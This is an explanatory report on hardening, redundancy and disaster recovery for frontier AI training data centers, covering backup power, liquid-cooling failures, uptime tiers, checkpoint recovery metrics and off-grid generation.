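# Hardening, redundancy and disaster recovery for frontier AI compute

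## What can stop an AI training site, and what recovery means

Companies train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, in a small number of very large data centers. A data center is a building or campus of computers, with the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. At a training site, a cluster of tens of thousands of networked accelerators (chips built for AI calculation, such as GPUs and TPUs) works on one calculation for weeks or months.

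The largest of these sites can draw as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment at Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, about 946 at Colossus 2 and about 824 at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI, a research group, works partly from satellite images and expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Putting so many chips at one site keeps them close enough to work together quickly, but it also means that one event can idle all of them.

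### Electricity, heat and data

A training site gets power from the public grid, on-site generators, or both. Grid electricity arrives at 110 kilovolts or more. In the setup *The anatomy of AI power* describes, a transformer in the site's substation lowers it to between 11 and 35 kilovolts. The electricity then passes through switchgear, the heavy switches and breakers that divide the supply and cut off faults. Further transformers lower it to 415 or 480 volts, which the equipment vendor Giga Energy says is the usual level inside the buildings, and smaller units feed the individual racks.

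Many sites keep backup equipment alongside this chain. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) is a bank of batteries that carries the load for the seconds a diesel or gas generator needs to start. McKinsey's *Beyond compute* lists backup equipment separately from distribution equipment such as switchgear and cabling. The distinction matters for protection because a generator can replace the grid, but its power can't reach the racks through a burnt-out switchboard.

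An ordinary rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, uses about 10 kilowatts, while one holding 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs uses more than 100, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Nearly all the power a GPU rack uses turns into heat, which air cannot carry away fast enough. Liquid coolant therefore runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to a loop of water, which carries it out of the halls to chillers, cooling towers or banks of fans. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin has 172 twenty-foot fans along its exterior, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure*, and a separate cooling building and 72.6 miles of mechanical piping, according to the researcher Glenn Lockwood. This outdoor machinery has to stand in the open, so strong walls around the computers don't protect it. The backup generators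 are usually nearby, and Epoch AI uses both to recognize data centers from above.

Very fast links join the GPUs within a rack, and a larger network joins the racks. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), on the second Fairwater site near Atlanta, describes a single network for hundreds of thousands of GPUs. In the usual form of training, each accelerator computes its share of a step and then exchanges results with the others before the next step begins, so one failed network card can stall the whole run. Fiber connections to the outside bring in data and software, carry copies out, and sometimes link several sites into one system.

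All this equipment serves to advance the training state, which consists of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the optimizer values that steer the adjustment, the position in the training data and the random-number seeds. During a run, the working copy is held in the machines' memory, which is erased when the power goes out. Operators therefore save a copy, called a checkpoint, at intervals. A company can order a new building or transformer, but if no copy of the training state survives, it has to compute that state again.

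### From one chip to a whole region

The smallest and by far the most common event is the loss of one accelerator, cable or server. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, says that software takes the faulty server out of service and the run restarts on healthy ones. The repaired server must pass a test of two hours or more before it returns. Some faults are hard to notice. Broken network cards in Reflection's cluster left the run hanging, without crashing it, until a timer stopped it.

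A whole hall of racks goes down when equipment they share fails, such as a coolant loop or a switchboard. If nothing has burnt, repairs can take just hours. In late 2025, a procedural error during maintenance stopped a chiller at a data center run by CyrusOne, and the 11-hour outage disrupted trading on the CME exchange. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), published by the data center certifier Uptime Institute, lists it among the year's worst outages.

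A power failure, fire or attack can stop a whole site. Several power events made Reflection's entire fleet unusable. A battery fire in 2025 permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of South Korean government data, and in 2026 Iranian strikes hit three Amazon Web Services data centers in the Gulf, as the Modern War Institute recounts. Power failures are more common than fires or attacks. Of 96 operators surveyed by the Uptime Institute, 45% blamed power for their latest damaging outage. In a separate survey, UPS failures were the leading cause of power outages, followed by failures of transfer switches and generators, all of which operators install to prevent interruptions. These surveys cover all kinds of data centers, not just AI sites. Donnellan and colleagues think AI sites may fail more often because of their scale and energy use, but they do not yet have the data to show it.

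A regional event affects many sites through something they share, such as the grid, a fiber route or the weather. *Large Load Risk*, by Henry for the grid-reliability body Texas RE, describes one from July 22, 2026. After a fault on a single 230-kilovolt line, many data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power, and the grid lost roughly 3,000 megawatts of demand at once.

A disturbance that affects a wide area can still be short. In an earlier one of the same kind, the grid's frequency settled again in about four minutes, according to the *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. A wrecked transformer harms only one site but can take years to replace. EEPower's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* puts the average delivery time for power transformers at 128 weeks in mid-2025, and pv magazine (2026) cites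 PwC analysts who put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years. Borrowing one is seldom easy, because manufacturers build only about 1.3 large transformers to each design, according to *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026). An operator that wants to recover within weeks therefore needs to own a spare already or have another site to move its work to.

### Withstanding, continuing and restarting

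Suppose a storm strikes the substation that feeds a training site. If the substation is strong enough to withstand the storm, the training run continues uninterrupted. Hardening means making a structure or system strong enough to withstand such events. If the substation fails but batteries and generators take over, the run continues on backup power. If those fail too, the run stops, and someone has to restart it from a checkpoint, on the same machines or on others.

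People use the word "resilience" for hardening, redundancy and disaster recovery alike, and the confusion can be expensive because money spent on one often does little for another. A thick roof will not protect a training run from a failed pump. Spare generators do not help after a fire in the hall, and even a perfect copy of the training state at a distant site is useless until somebody finds a cluster to load it on. The US standards agency NIST, in its contingency planning guide for federal systems, keeps infrastructure protection, continuity of operations and disaster recovery in separate plans. It reserves disaster recovery plans for disruptions that force a move to another location.

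Software can let part of a training run continue while the part that failed recovers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a run divided into data-parallel replicas, groups of accelerators that each hold a full copy of the model and train on their own share of the data. When one group fails, the others stall for about three minutes and then continue without it while it recovers.

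### Measures of failure and recovery

Four measures recur in the literature.

- Mean time between failures is the average running time between interruptions of a system. If each of 100 servers fails once in 100 days, and any failure stops the run, the cluster's figure is about one day.
- Recovery time is how long after a failure work resumes; planners call the target the recovery time objective. A run that stops at 2:00 and computes its next step at 2:10 has a recovery time of ten minutes.
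- Recovery point is how far back the last usable copy lies, and so how much work is lost; the target is the recovery point objective. If that run's last checkpoint dates from 1:30, half an hour of work is gone.
- Goodput is the share of allocated cluster time spent on useful training. A cluster that spends 80 of its 100 allocated hours on steps that count toward the final model has a goodput of 80%.

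Reflection's training run on 6,144 GPUs lasted 21.9 days, of which the cluster spent 1.7 on other work. It needed 103 recoveries, or one every 4.7 hours of the remaining time. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new training step, with 5.5 minutes spent detecting the failure, clearing the old job and scheduling a new one, and 4.2 minutes starting the training software. The median restart took 34 minutes to reach 90% of normal speed, and 19 attempts crashed again before getting back to speed. Goodput was 77.0% for the whole run and 92.3% for the last fifth of the steps, after engineers had retuned alarms, checkpoint frequency and fault detection. The *Beam Model Technical Report* does not count the slow return to normal speed against goodput, so the real loss was larger than these figures suggest.

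Published figures also differ in what they count. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports an "effective training time ratio", productive time divided by elapsed time, of up to 97%. That figure is the level at which a cumulative measure plateaued, while Reflection's 77.0% is an average over a whole run, including the days lent to other work. The two figures are therefore a poor basis for comparing how well the companies recover.

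Size makes everything harder. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) states the rule: at a fixed failure rate per chip, the cluster's mean time between failures falls in proportion to the number of chips. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for network links alone. If each link lasts five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs will probably see its first failure in under half an hour. (Five years is about 43,800 hours; divided among 100,000 links, that leaves 26 minutes.)

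Reflection's rate, scaled up the same way to 98,000 GPUs, comes to one interruption every 18 minutes. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* assumes the same rate for a cluster of that size, though the match is partly coincidence, since some of Reflection's stoppages came from software and power and would not increase in proportion to the number of GPUs. If each failure stalls the whole cluster for ten minutes, a recovery time that was tolerable at 6,000 GPUs, only eight of every 18 minutes remain for training, or 44%. Letting the surviving replicas keep training raises the estimate to 80%.

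### Why training can wait, and what it loses

An outage of a live AI service immediately disrupts the people and businesses that depend on it. If a training run pauses for an afternoon, the company pays for idle accelerators and gets the model an afternoon later, but no users lose service.

A crash destroys more work in training, however, than in serving. A service that crashes loses the requests in progress, and it can reload the same finished model on other machines. A training run builds its result over time, so a crash erases all progress since the last checkpoint. On 100,000 accelerators, losing half an hour of steps means repeating 50,000 accelerator-hours of work.

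Some builders have concluded that training sites need less backup. Donnellan and colleagues report that a number of large sites went up quickly on designs borrowed from cryptocurrency mining, though they also see a more recent trend toward sturdier ones. Microsoft chose its Atlanta location for a strong grid connection and left out UPS systems, on-site generation and duplicate power feeds for the GPUs. It says the site can achieve 99.99% availability, which permits about 53 minutes without power a year. For training, though, how often the power fails matters more than how long it stays off. Ten dips of a few seconds would barely change the availability figure, but each one that tripped the cluster could set training back by about an hour of restarting and slow running, plus the work since the last checkpoint.

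Training differs less from a live service during reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the graded results. Much of the cluster generates these attempts in the way a live service answers requests, and Reflection could often repair that part while the trainer kept running. When one fault disabled several racks at once, the run lost about 7% of the groups of attempts in a single batch.

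### When backups fail together

If two backups each fail 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, they fail together 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). Much of the appeal of redundancy rests on this calculation, which is valid only if the failures are independent. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several backups assumed to be independent.

Nuclear engineers have a simple way to put a number on this. In the beta-factor model, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out in its risk handbook, a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from causes that strike every unit at once. Take β as one tenth. Each backup then fails alone 0.9% of the time, and a shared cause disables both 0.1% of the time:

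(0.009 × 0.009) + 0.001 = 0.001081

The chance of losing both backups is therefore about 0.11%, roughly eleven times the figure for independent backups. Nearly all of it comes from the shared term, so adding a third identical backup lowers the chance of losing all of them only from 0.108% to 0.100%. Keeping two backups and halving β to one twentieth lowers it to 0.059%. After the second backup, money is better spent on making the backups different from each other than on adding another.

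The one-tenth figure is an illustration, and the true fraction at AI sites could be higher or lower. The model is also crude because it assumes that either one unit fails or all of them do. The NRC finds it useful where data are scarce, but uses a more detailed method in its own plant models.

Its handbook lists service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance as factors that tend to link failures. Examples at a training site could include two generators on one fuel tank, two fiber cables in one trench or two chillers under one control program. Buying from a second supplier doesn't always help, because two manufacturers may use much the same design. Maintenance crews are another link, and 92% of the operators in one Uptime Institute survey said human error was at least a minor contributor to their outages.

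In July 2026, sites across Northern Virginia were exposed to the same problem because they shared similar designs. According to Power Magazine, no individual protective setting was wrong. Companies had copied reference designs from campus to campus, so the same voltage dip switched one UPS after another to battery. The transfers protected the computers but disturbed the grid that all those sites depended on. A company that reuses its first campus's design for a second will have the same weakness at both.

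## Backup power, cooling and uptime tiers inside one site

A training run can continue through a failed pump or a grid outage if the site has spare equipment ready to take over. How well this works depends on how many spares the operator buys and how engineers connect them.

### Spare units and second systems

A hall that draws 12 megawatts needs four 3-megawatt generators. Engineers write N for the number of units the load needs, so here N is four. With exactly four generators, the loss of any one leaves the hall short of power. An N+1 design has five, any four of which can carry the hall. A 2N design duplicates the whole system, with eight generators in two groups of four, each group with its own switchboard and cables.

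One spare generator (N+1) adds 25% to a set of four but only 5% to a set of 20, so N+1 gets relatively cheaper as sites grow. The same notation applies to cooling. Google installs six coolant pumping units where five would carry the load, and reports 99.999% uptime for its liquid-cooled machines since 2020 (Google, 2025).

Suppose each generator is out of action 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. A site that needs four generators and has no spare then falls short 3.9% of the time. Adding a fifth (N+1) cuts that to 0.10%. Two separate groups of four that cannot share generators are both short 0.16% of the time (3.9% × 3.9%), which is slightly worse than N+1 despite three more machines.

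The ranking reverses once switchboard failures are included. If each board is down 0.5% of the time, the N+1 hall, with all five generators on one board, lacks full backup about 0.6% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the 2N hall. A second system helps mostly by duplicating the parts that an N+1 design has only one of.

### The four tiers

The Uptime Institute (2021) grades data centers by what happens to the computers when equipment fails or needs servicing. It created its four tiers in the mid-1990s and is the only body that certifies sites against them, though the US Telecommunications Industry Association has a similar scheme (*Tier Wars*, Mission Critical).

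Tier I, basic capacity, includes a UPS, dedicated cooling and an engine generator. It has no spares, so maintenance means shutting down the site. Tier II adds redundant components, such as the fifth generator, but power and coolant still reach the computers by one path. Tier III is "concurrently maintainable", which means staff can switch off any component or path for planned work while the computers keep running. A Tier IV site is fault tolerant, so the computers also keep running when a component or path fails without warning.

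The table's equipment requirements come from Siemens, and its uptime percentages come from two other vendors, in AKCP's *Data Center Tier Classification* (2021) and HPE's *Data Center Tiers*. The last column is the downtime those percentages imply over a year of 8,760 hours.

| Tier | Units installed | Main power paths | Availability often quoted | Hours down per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | N | One | 99.671% | 28.8 |
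| II | N+1 | One | 99.741% | 22.7 |
| III | N+1 | One active, one alternate | 99.982% | 1.6 |
| IV | N still available after any failure | Two active at once | 99.995% | 0.4 |

The Uptime Institute no longer endorses these percentages. It removed expected downtime from the standard in 2009, on the grounds that the way staff run a site can greatly affect availability, however good the design. The figures were already imprecise. Connectix Cabling Systems' *Tier Classification* explains the 99.995% as a five-year average of four years without downtime and one with about four hours of it (99.954% availability), but those five years average 99.991%.

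Most data centers aim for Tier III. In DCD's *Understanding data center tier classifications*, Matt Stansberry of the Uptime Institute says one reason is safety, because electricians can service equipment without working on live circuits. A design that meets a tier on paper may still fall short once built. The Uptime Institute says builders execute more than 85% of designs incorrectly, though it sells the inspections that find these mistakes.

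### When the grid fails

At a site with full backup, a grid failure sets off four steps.

1. The batteries take over. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* gives a response time of four to five milliseconds for one of the company's UPS models, fast enough for the computers to keep running.
2. The generators start. In a 2013 failure model for an air-cooled site, which ACHR News' *The heat is on but the CRACs are off now what* describes, the first one supplies power after ten seconds.
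3. Switches disconnect the dead grid and connect the generators, which pick up the load in stages. In the same model, pumps and fans get power at 20 seconds and all the chillers by 45 seconds. The chillers then need time to restart, and full cooling returns only after eight and a half minutes.
4. Once the grid has been steady for a while, the controls move the load back and the generators stop. The batteries then recharge. If the grid fails again before they finish, less reserve remains.

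The generators can carry the site for as long as fuel lasts. But any of the handovers can go wrong, which is why backup equipment itself causes so many power outages. Operators reduce the risk by giving each server two power cords, fed by separate paths. In the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, Donnellan and colleagues found a marked rise in outages linked to transfer switches, power distribution units and equipment with only one cord.

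Backup batteries can sit in a central room or in the racks. Google Cloud puts them in the racks, so a failed battery unit affects only one rack and the power goes through fewer conversions. Donnellan and colleagues report that major data center fires are gradually increasing and that lithium-ion UPS batteries are a clear contributor, though part of the increase may reflect the number of new buildings.

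### When the coolant stops

To save money, most operators put the computers on battery backup but not the cooling, according to *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023). The pumps and chillers therefore stop for up to a minute after a grid failure while the chips keep producing heat. The key measure is the ride-through time, the interval between losing cooling and having to slow or stop the computers.

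When cooling fails, air-cooled halls have at least a minute, and often several, before servers overheat, according to *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research from ASHRAE, the US society of heating and cooling engineers. Liquid-cooled racks have far less time. In a 2017 experiment described in *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia shut off both coolant pumps serving a rack of 14 servers. With coolant at 45°C, the hottest-running processors began to throttle (slow themselves to limit heat) after 23 seconds at full load, 56 seconds at a quarter of full load, and about five minutes when idle. With coolant at 20°C, they began to throttle after 34 seconds at full load.

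Those processors were rated at 160 watts. ASHRAE wants new tests at up to 1,000 watts per chip, and said in late 2025 that nobody had published data on how fast coolant can safely warm after a failure. Vertiv, which sells backup power for pumps, says a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second, but cites no test. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026), also from a vendor, says only "seconds". Davis and Bizo put the time at seconds for ordinary coolant plates and 30 to 60 seconds for plates in which the coolant boils. Servers submerged in tanks of fluid last minutes.

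A generator that starts in ten seconds may be too late to keep a dense AI rack from overheating. Throttling protects the chips at first, but one throttled rack slows the whole run. If the heat keeps building, the chips shut down or suffer damage.

Pumping coolant takes little power. By Vertiv's figures, a UPS rated at 90 to 120 kilovolt-amperes, or 2 to 3% of the computing load, can run the pumps for 4 megawatts of computers. Vertiv recommends a separate UPS for the pumps because their motors draw up to 1.5 times their normal current when they start, which could trip a UPS designed for servers. Pumps without a UPS can stop when the voltage dips by 10 to 15%, while the servers keep running.

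The pumps only move heat from the chips into the building's water, which keeps warming until the chillers restart. Wild (2026), in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, modeled a grid failure at a liquid-cooled site for the engineering firm Cundall. Without battery-backed pumps or stored cold water, temperatures passed the accepted limits within seconds. Batteries on the pumps and fans helped somewhat, and a tank of chilled water helped most. In a live test at the site, the tank's temperatures matched the model to within 0.2°C.

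The size of such a tank follows from the heat it must absorb. To carry 4 megawatts for the eight and a half minutes in the restart model, with the water warming by 10°C, a site needs:

4,000 kW × 510 s ÷ (4.18 kJ/kg·°C × 10°C) ≈ 48,800 kg

That is about 49 cubic meters of water, which would fit in a cube less than four meters on a side. Stored water can also help the chillers restart. Wild describes cases in Sydney where chillers restarted, but the returning water was so hot that they built up too much pressure and shut down again within minutes.

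When a single pump fails and the power stays on, the outcome depends on whether its spare is already running. In the 2017 experiment, stopping one of two running pumps left about 68% of the flow. A spare that has to start from rest leaves a gap in the flow, and at these densities even a few seconds matter. ASHRAE therefore recommends active redundancy, more stored cooling, and plans to move work elsewhere before servers throttle, according to DCD's *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory*. A chiller failure allows more time because the water already in the pipes and tanks is still cold. Sensors detect the rising temperature and a standby chiller starts, while the stored water keeps cooling the servers for the minutes the chiller needs to reach full output.

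Spare pumps don't protect against leaks. Water inside a server can short-circuit it immediately, and Davis and Bizo expect repairs will often require shutting down everything on the same cooling loop. The data center company NTT has a second loop so staff can isolate the leaking section and keep the rest running, according to DCD's *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking*.

### What redundancy costs

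For the 12-megawatt hall, N+1 requires 25% more generator capacity, while 2N requires 100% more, plus a second set of switchboards and cables. By a rough rule of thumb, a whole Tier I building costs $7 million to $10 million per megawatt, excluding the computers. Tier II costs 1.2 to 1.4 times as much, Tier III 1.6 to 2 times and Tier IV 2.2 to 3 times. At those rates, the hall would cost $84 million to $120 million at Tier I and $134 million to $240 million at Tier III. These multipliers are good for early planning at best, and may not apply to very large campuses.

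Idle generators use little energy, but a UPS loses some of the power that passes through it all year round. Suppose it loses 1% of its rated capacity whatever the load, plus 2% of the power it delivers. UPS losses then equal 3% of the hall's power with N, 3.25% with N+1 and 4% with 2N, where both systems stay on at partial load. Going from N to 2N would waste about another 1,050 megawatt-hours a year.

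### Training halls with less backup

Microsoft avoided much of this expense at its Atlanta site by leaving out backup power and second feeds for the GPUs. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) estimates the site at 636 megawatts of computing equipment and $24.1 billion. Microsoft says it chose this design to cut costs and build faster, and that the site can reach 99.99% availability at the cost of 99.9% (almost nine hours of downtime a year). It does not publish the dollar savings.

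The GPU halls would not qualify even for Tier I, which requires a UPS and a generator. The Uptime Institute regards on-site generation as the only reliable source of power. Yet Microsoft promises availability between the percentages often quoted for Tiers III and IV. A tier describes what equipment can fail without stopping the computers, while Microsoft's figure is a forecast that depends largely on the reliability of the local grid. Leaving out the UPS has one advantage for cooling, because in a blackout the GPUs stop producing heat at the same moment as the pumps stop.

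Speed may matter as much as money. Donnellan and colleagues report long delays for generators, switchgear and UPS systems. They say some owners have turned to second-hand or unproven substitutes, which probably contributed to several failures. Some designers keep backup power but change its form. Verrus, a Google spin-off, relies on batteries and software instead of generators, according to Lawrence's *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise* (2026).

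Lawrence, who heads research at the Uptime Institute, expects few builders to go as far as Microsoft. He says full emergency backup at campuses above 100 megawatts often costs tens of millions of dollars to install, but the computers cost so much more that any outage is expensive. He cites outages in early 2024 that cost Applied Digital, a cryptocurrency-mining host that has since moved into AI, more than $60 million in lost production.

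His argument is weaker for training on a strong grid. Spread over five years, Atlanta's $24.1 billion comes to about $13 million a day. If backup cost $50 million per 100 megawatts, covering the whole site would cost $318 million, as much as 24 idle days. A grid with 99.9% uptime would be down for less than two days in those five years. Backup for training would pay for itself only if blackouts totaled weeks, or if the company valued its computing time far above what it paid for the equipment.

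Lawrence's other objection is harder to answer. He argues that most data centers will have to run a mix of work, and that nobody knows what a hall will be used for several years from now. Microsoft itself advertises Fairwater as flexible, and Uptime Institute's *AI Training and Infrastructure Survey 2025* (2025) found that 71% of organizations doing both training and inference (running finished models for users) used the same infrastructure for both. Only 41 organizations answered that question, and few of them are likely to resemble a frontier lab.

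If a hall without backup starts serving users, its owner can add batteries and second feeds later, though that means rebuilding around working machines. The owner can also send users' requests to another site when the power fails. Rerouting may well be enough for Microsoft, which has many sites, if it keeps suitable accelerators free elsewhere. Lawrence doubts that many companies will be able to afford such spare capacity. A company whose only large cluster is in that hall can't reroute requests this way.

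### What a tier rating leaves out

A tier rating applies to the power and cooling plant, and in liquid-cooled halls it may not extend to the chips. Davis and Bizo found no agreed way to make liquid cooling concurrently maintainable or fault tolerant. In some contracts, the building operator's responsibility ends where the building's water enters the coolant pumping unit. Some racks come with a built-in unit that has no spare, so a Tier III building can contain racks that depend on a single pump.

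The ratings also cover planned maintenance and individual failures, such as a broken chiller or a severed power path. In the Siemens summary, only Tier IV requires builders to put redundant systems in separate compartments. At Tier III, both power paths may run through one room, where a single fire could burn both. Tier IV's walls should confine such a fire to one path, but a site-wide flood or a strike on the building could still disable both paths, including all eight generators and both switchboards in the 2N hall.

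## On-site generation, fuel and running without the grid

Backup generators and batteries cover outages that end within hours. If a disaster shuts down the local grid for a week or wrecks the campus substation, the operator needs a power plant and a steady supply of fuel. Running a site on its own generation while disconnected from the public grid is called islanding. Some new campuses can island when they need to, and others have no grid connection at all.

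Most developers build on-site power plants for speed rather than protection. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey by the research firm Cleanview, reports that connecting a data center to the grid can take seven years in parts of Virginia. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) cites a newer Cleanview count of 4.9 gigawatts of on-site gas generation operating at US data centers and 15.8 gigawatts under construction. Developers have announced more than 115 gigawatts.

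### What an island has to supply

Generators must match the load from moment to moment. When they supply too much power, they speed up and the frequency of the current rises above its normal 60 hertz (cycles per second), and when they supply too little, it falls. On the public grid, thousands of heavy spinning rotors slow these changes, and power plants across a wide area help hold the voltage steady. A site running without the grid has to do both with its own machines.

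A campus running without the grid needs spare generating units, because some are always under repair. The cloud company Nebius ordered 328 megawatts of fuel cells to get about 250 megawatts of guaranteed power. At that ratio, a campus that needs one gigawatt would install about 1.3 gigawatts.

Short circuits are harder to handle at an off-grid site. A breaker detects a short circuit by the surge of current it causes. Engines and turbines can deliver five to ten times their rated current into a short circuit, but batteries, solar panels and fuel cells deliver only 1.2 to two times theirs, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026). An off-grid site without engines or turbines may therefore fail to cut off its own short circuits. Builders can add synchronous condensers, which are large spinning machines that supply the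 surge without burning fuel.

If a site running without the grid loses all power, it must restart its generators without outside electricity, which is called a black start. A turbine needs electricity to turn its shaft and run its oil pumps before it can generate any. A battery or a small engine can supply this. Operators then restore the cooling and bring back the racks in blocks small enough not to stall the generators.

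### Swings in training load

The accelerators in a training run compute and wait in sync, so their power use rises and falls together. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes power changes of tens to hundreds of megawatts per second when a job starts, saves a checkpoint or recovers from a fault. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes faster oscillations, at 5 to 30 cycles per second, that can be superimposed on the slower swings.

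*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) reports that gas turbines can change their output by about 10 to 15% of their rating per minute. For a gigawatt of turbines, that is only about two megawatts per second. When the load changes faster than this, the rotors absorb the difference by speeding up or slowing down, and repeated swings can wear out their shafts. The load at xAI's Colossus 1 site in Memphis jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, so xAI installed 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries.

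Ghosh and colleagues simulated a 300-megawatt off-grid site whose load repeatedly dropped to 200 megawatts. With eight turbines, just enough for the full load, the frequency rose as high as 61.5 hertz. Adding two spare turbines reduced the swings but did not solve the problem. Four turbines with a large grid-forming battery, which sets the site's voltage and frequency, kept both steady. A smaller battery that followed the turbines' frequency did little to help.

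The simulation scaled up the power use of a single Nvidia machine, as if every GPU on the campus changed its power draw in unison, so the simulated swings are probably too large. Operators can also reduce the swings by limiting how fast GPUs change their power draw or by keeping that draw above a minimum. The second method wastes some energy, because idle GPUs have to keep drawing power.

### From grid to island and back

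Suppose a campus has some generators already running alongside its grid connection when the grid fails.

1. Relays at the grid connection detect abnormal voltage or frequency. If the disturbance outlasts a preset limit, they open the main breaker.
2. A grid-forming battery takes over the voltage and frequency within about a tenth of a second. The servers' own backup batteries cover the gap.
3. The controls compare the load with the power available. If the load is too large, they pause training or switch off whole halls, but keep the coolant moving.
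4. More generators start. The battery covers the shortfall until they reach full power. Carrying a full gigawatt for ten minutes takes 167 megawatt-hours.
5. The generators carry the load and recharge the battery, while staff watch the fuel supply.
6. Once the grid is steady, the controls match the island's voltage, frequency and timing to it and close the breaker. The load then returns to the grid in stages.

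Ghosh and colleagues also simulated the separation, with a 300-megawatt battery and two small turbines, and found disturbances lasting only milliseconds.

How much load the controls must drop in step 3 depends on the size of the plant. A 1,000-megawatt campus with 250 megawatts of its own generation must drop 750 megawatts when the grid fails. Holbrook and colleagues describe the reverse case, a campus with 1,200 megawatts of generation that may import only 250 megawatts. At the same 1,000-megawatt load, it too must drop 750 megawatts if its plant fails.

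### Comparing the power sources

The start and delivery times below come mostly from Ghosh and colleagues, and the plant costs and permit thresholds from Holbrook and colleagues. Thomas gives the details of the engine and fuel cell orders.

| Source | Start time | Fuel on site | Delivery time | Cost | Emissions limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators | About 10 seconds | Tanks, refilled by truck | Long delays | Tens of millions of dollars at campuses above 100 MW | Permits usually allow only emergencies and tests |
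| Gas turbines | About 10 minutes | None without special storage | 18–24 months for small models, but many makers are sold out | About $5 billion per GW for a whole plant | Full review above 250 tons of any pollutant a year |
| Gas engines | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | None without special storage | 8–19 months for one 2 GW order | About $5 billion per GW for a whole plant | Full review above 250 tons of any pollutant a year |
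| Fuel cells | Hours from cold, so they run continuously | None without special storage | Main maker built about 1 GW a year in early 2026 | Up to $2.6 billion in fees in Nebius's ten-year deal | Lighter review, with about 92% less nitrogen oxide than turbines |
| Batteries | About 0.1 seconds | Minutes to hours of charge | 9–15 months | $40–60 per kWh | None on site |
| Solar with batteries | About 0.1 seconds from the batteries | Overnight charge, if the batteries are large enough | 9–15 months for the batteries | Varies with weather and land | None on site |
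| Nuclear | Hours to days | More than a year | About 2030 or later | Roughly $15 billion per GW at the newest US plant | Nuclear license |

A gas plant at $5 billion per gigawatt would add about 13% to the cost of a campus as expensive as Microsoft's in Atlanta. Air permits can be a bigger obstacle than cost. A plant of about 259 megawatts running all year reaches the 250-ton limit on nitrogen oxides, even with emissions well controlled at 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour. The limit is lower where the air is already polluted, and in Dallas and Houston it is 25 tons.

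Gas supplies most of the on-site power now in use. In mid-2026, Thomas counted 1,498 megawatts of turbines at xAI's two Colossus sites, 360 at Stargate Abilene and 132 at a Vantage site in Sterling, Virginia. Colossus 1 started off-grid but now has a grid connection. Stargate's Frontier campus in Texas was about to start in September 2026, with more than 500 gas engines to power 1.4 gigawatts of computers. Equinix, which runs data centers for many customers, has more than 100 megawatts of fuel cells, according to POWER's *Bloom Energy and Equinix* (2026). Stargate still only plans to build Project Jupiter in New Mexico, which would have up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells.

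The early record of on-site power is mixed. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the turbines at a small off-grid site in Virginia were down for 24 hours in July 2026. Stargate Abilene reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Holbrook and colleagues put the average availability of the US grid at about 99.93%, while some off-grid projects expect only 99% or 99.9%.

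Batteries can start almost instantly, but storing a day's power is expensive. Running a one-gigawatt site for a day takes 24,000 megawatt-hours, or 4,000 shipping containers of batteries holding six megawatt-hours each. The containers alone would cost about $1 billion to $1.4 billion.

Solar panels can recharge batteries on site. The data center company Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials run a small site in Nevada on 12 megawatts of solar and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. The site was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, which implies about 41 hours of downtime. If panels average a quarter of their rated output, a one-gigawatt campus would need four gigawatts of panels. It would also need about 250 times the Nevada site's battery capacity to store 16 hours of power for the night, and more to get through several cloudy days in a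 row.

A nuclear reactor holds enough fuel to run for more than a year, but no new reactor is close to powering an AI campus. Fermi America plans four large reactors in Texas but is starting with gas. Meta has signed a deal for a 1.2-gigawatt group of reactors in Ohio that could start around 2030, and is building gas plants there in the meantime.

### Two days of diesel

Diesel is the usual choice for emergencies because it can wait in a tank. A large generator burns about 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour. For a gigawatt campus:

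1,000,000 kW × 24 h = 24,000,000 kWh per day

24,000,000 kWh × 0.27 L/kWh ≈ 6.5 million liters per day

Running the campus for two days takes 13 million liters of fuel, or about 340 tanker loads of 38,000 liters. To keep running after that, it would need a full tanker every eight and a half minutes. After a regional disaster, hospitals and other data centers would be ordering from the same suppliers, and roads might be blocked.

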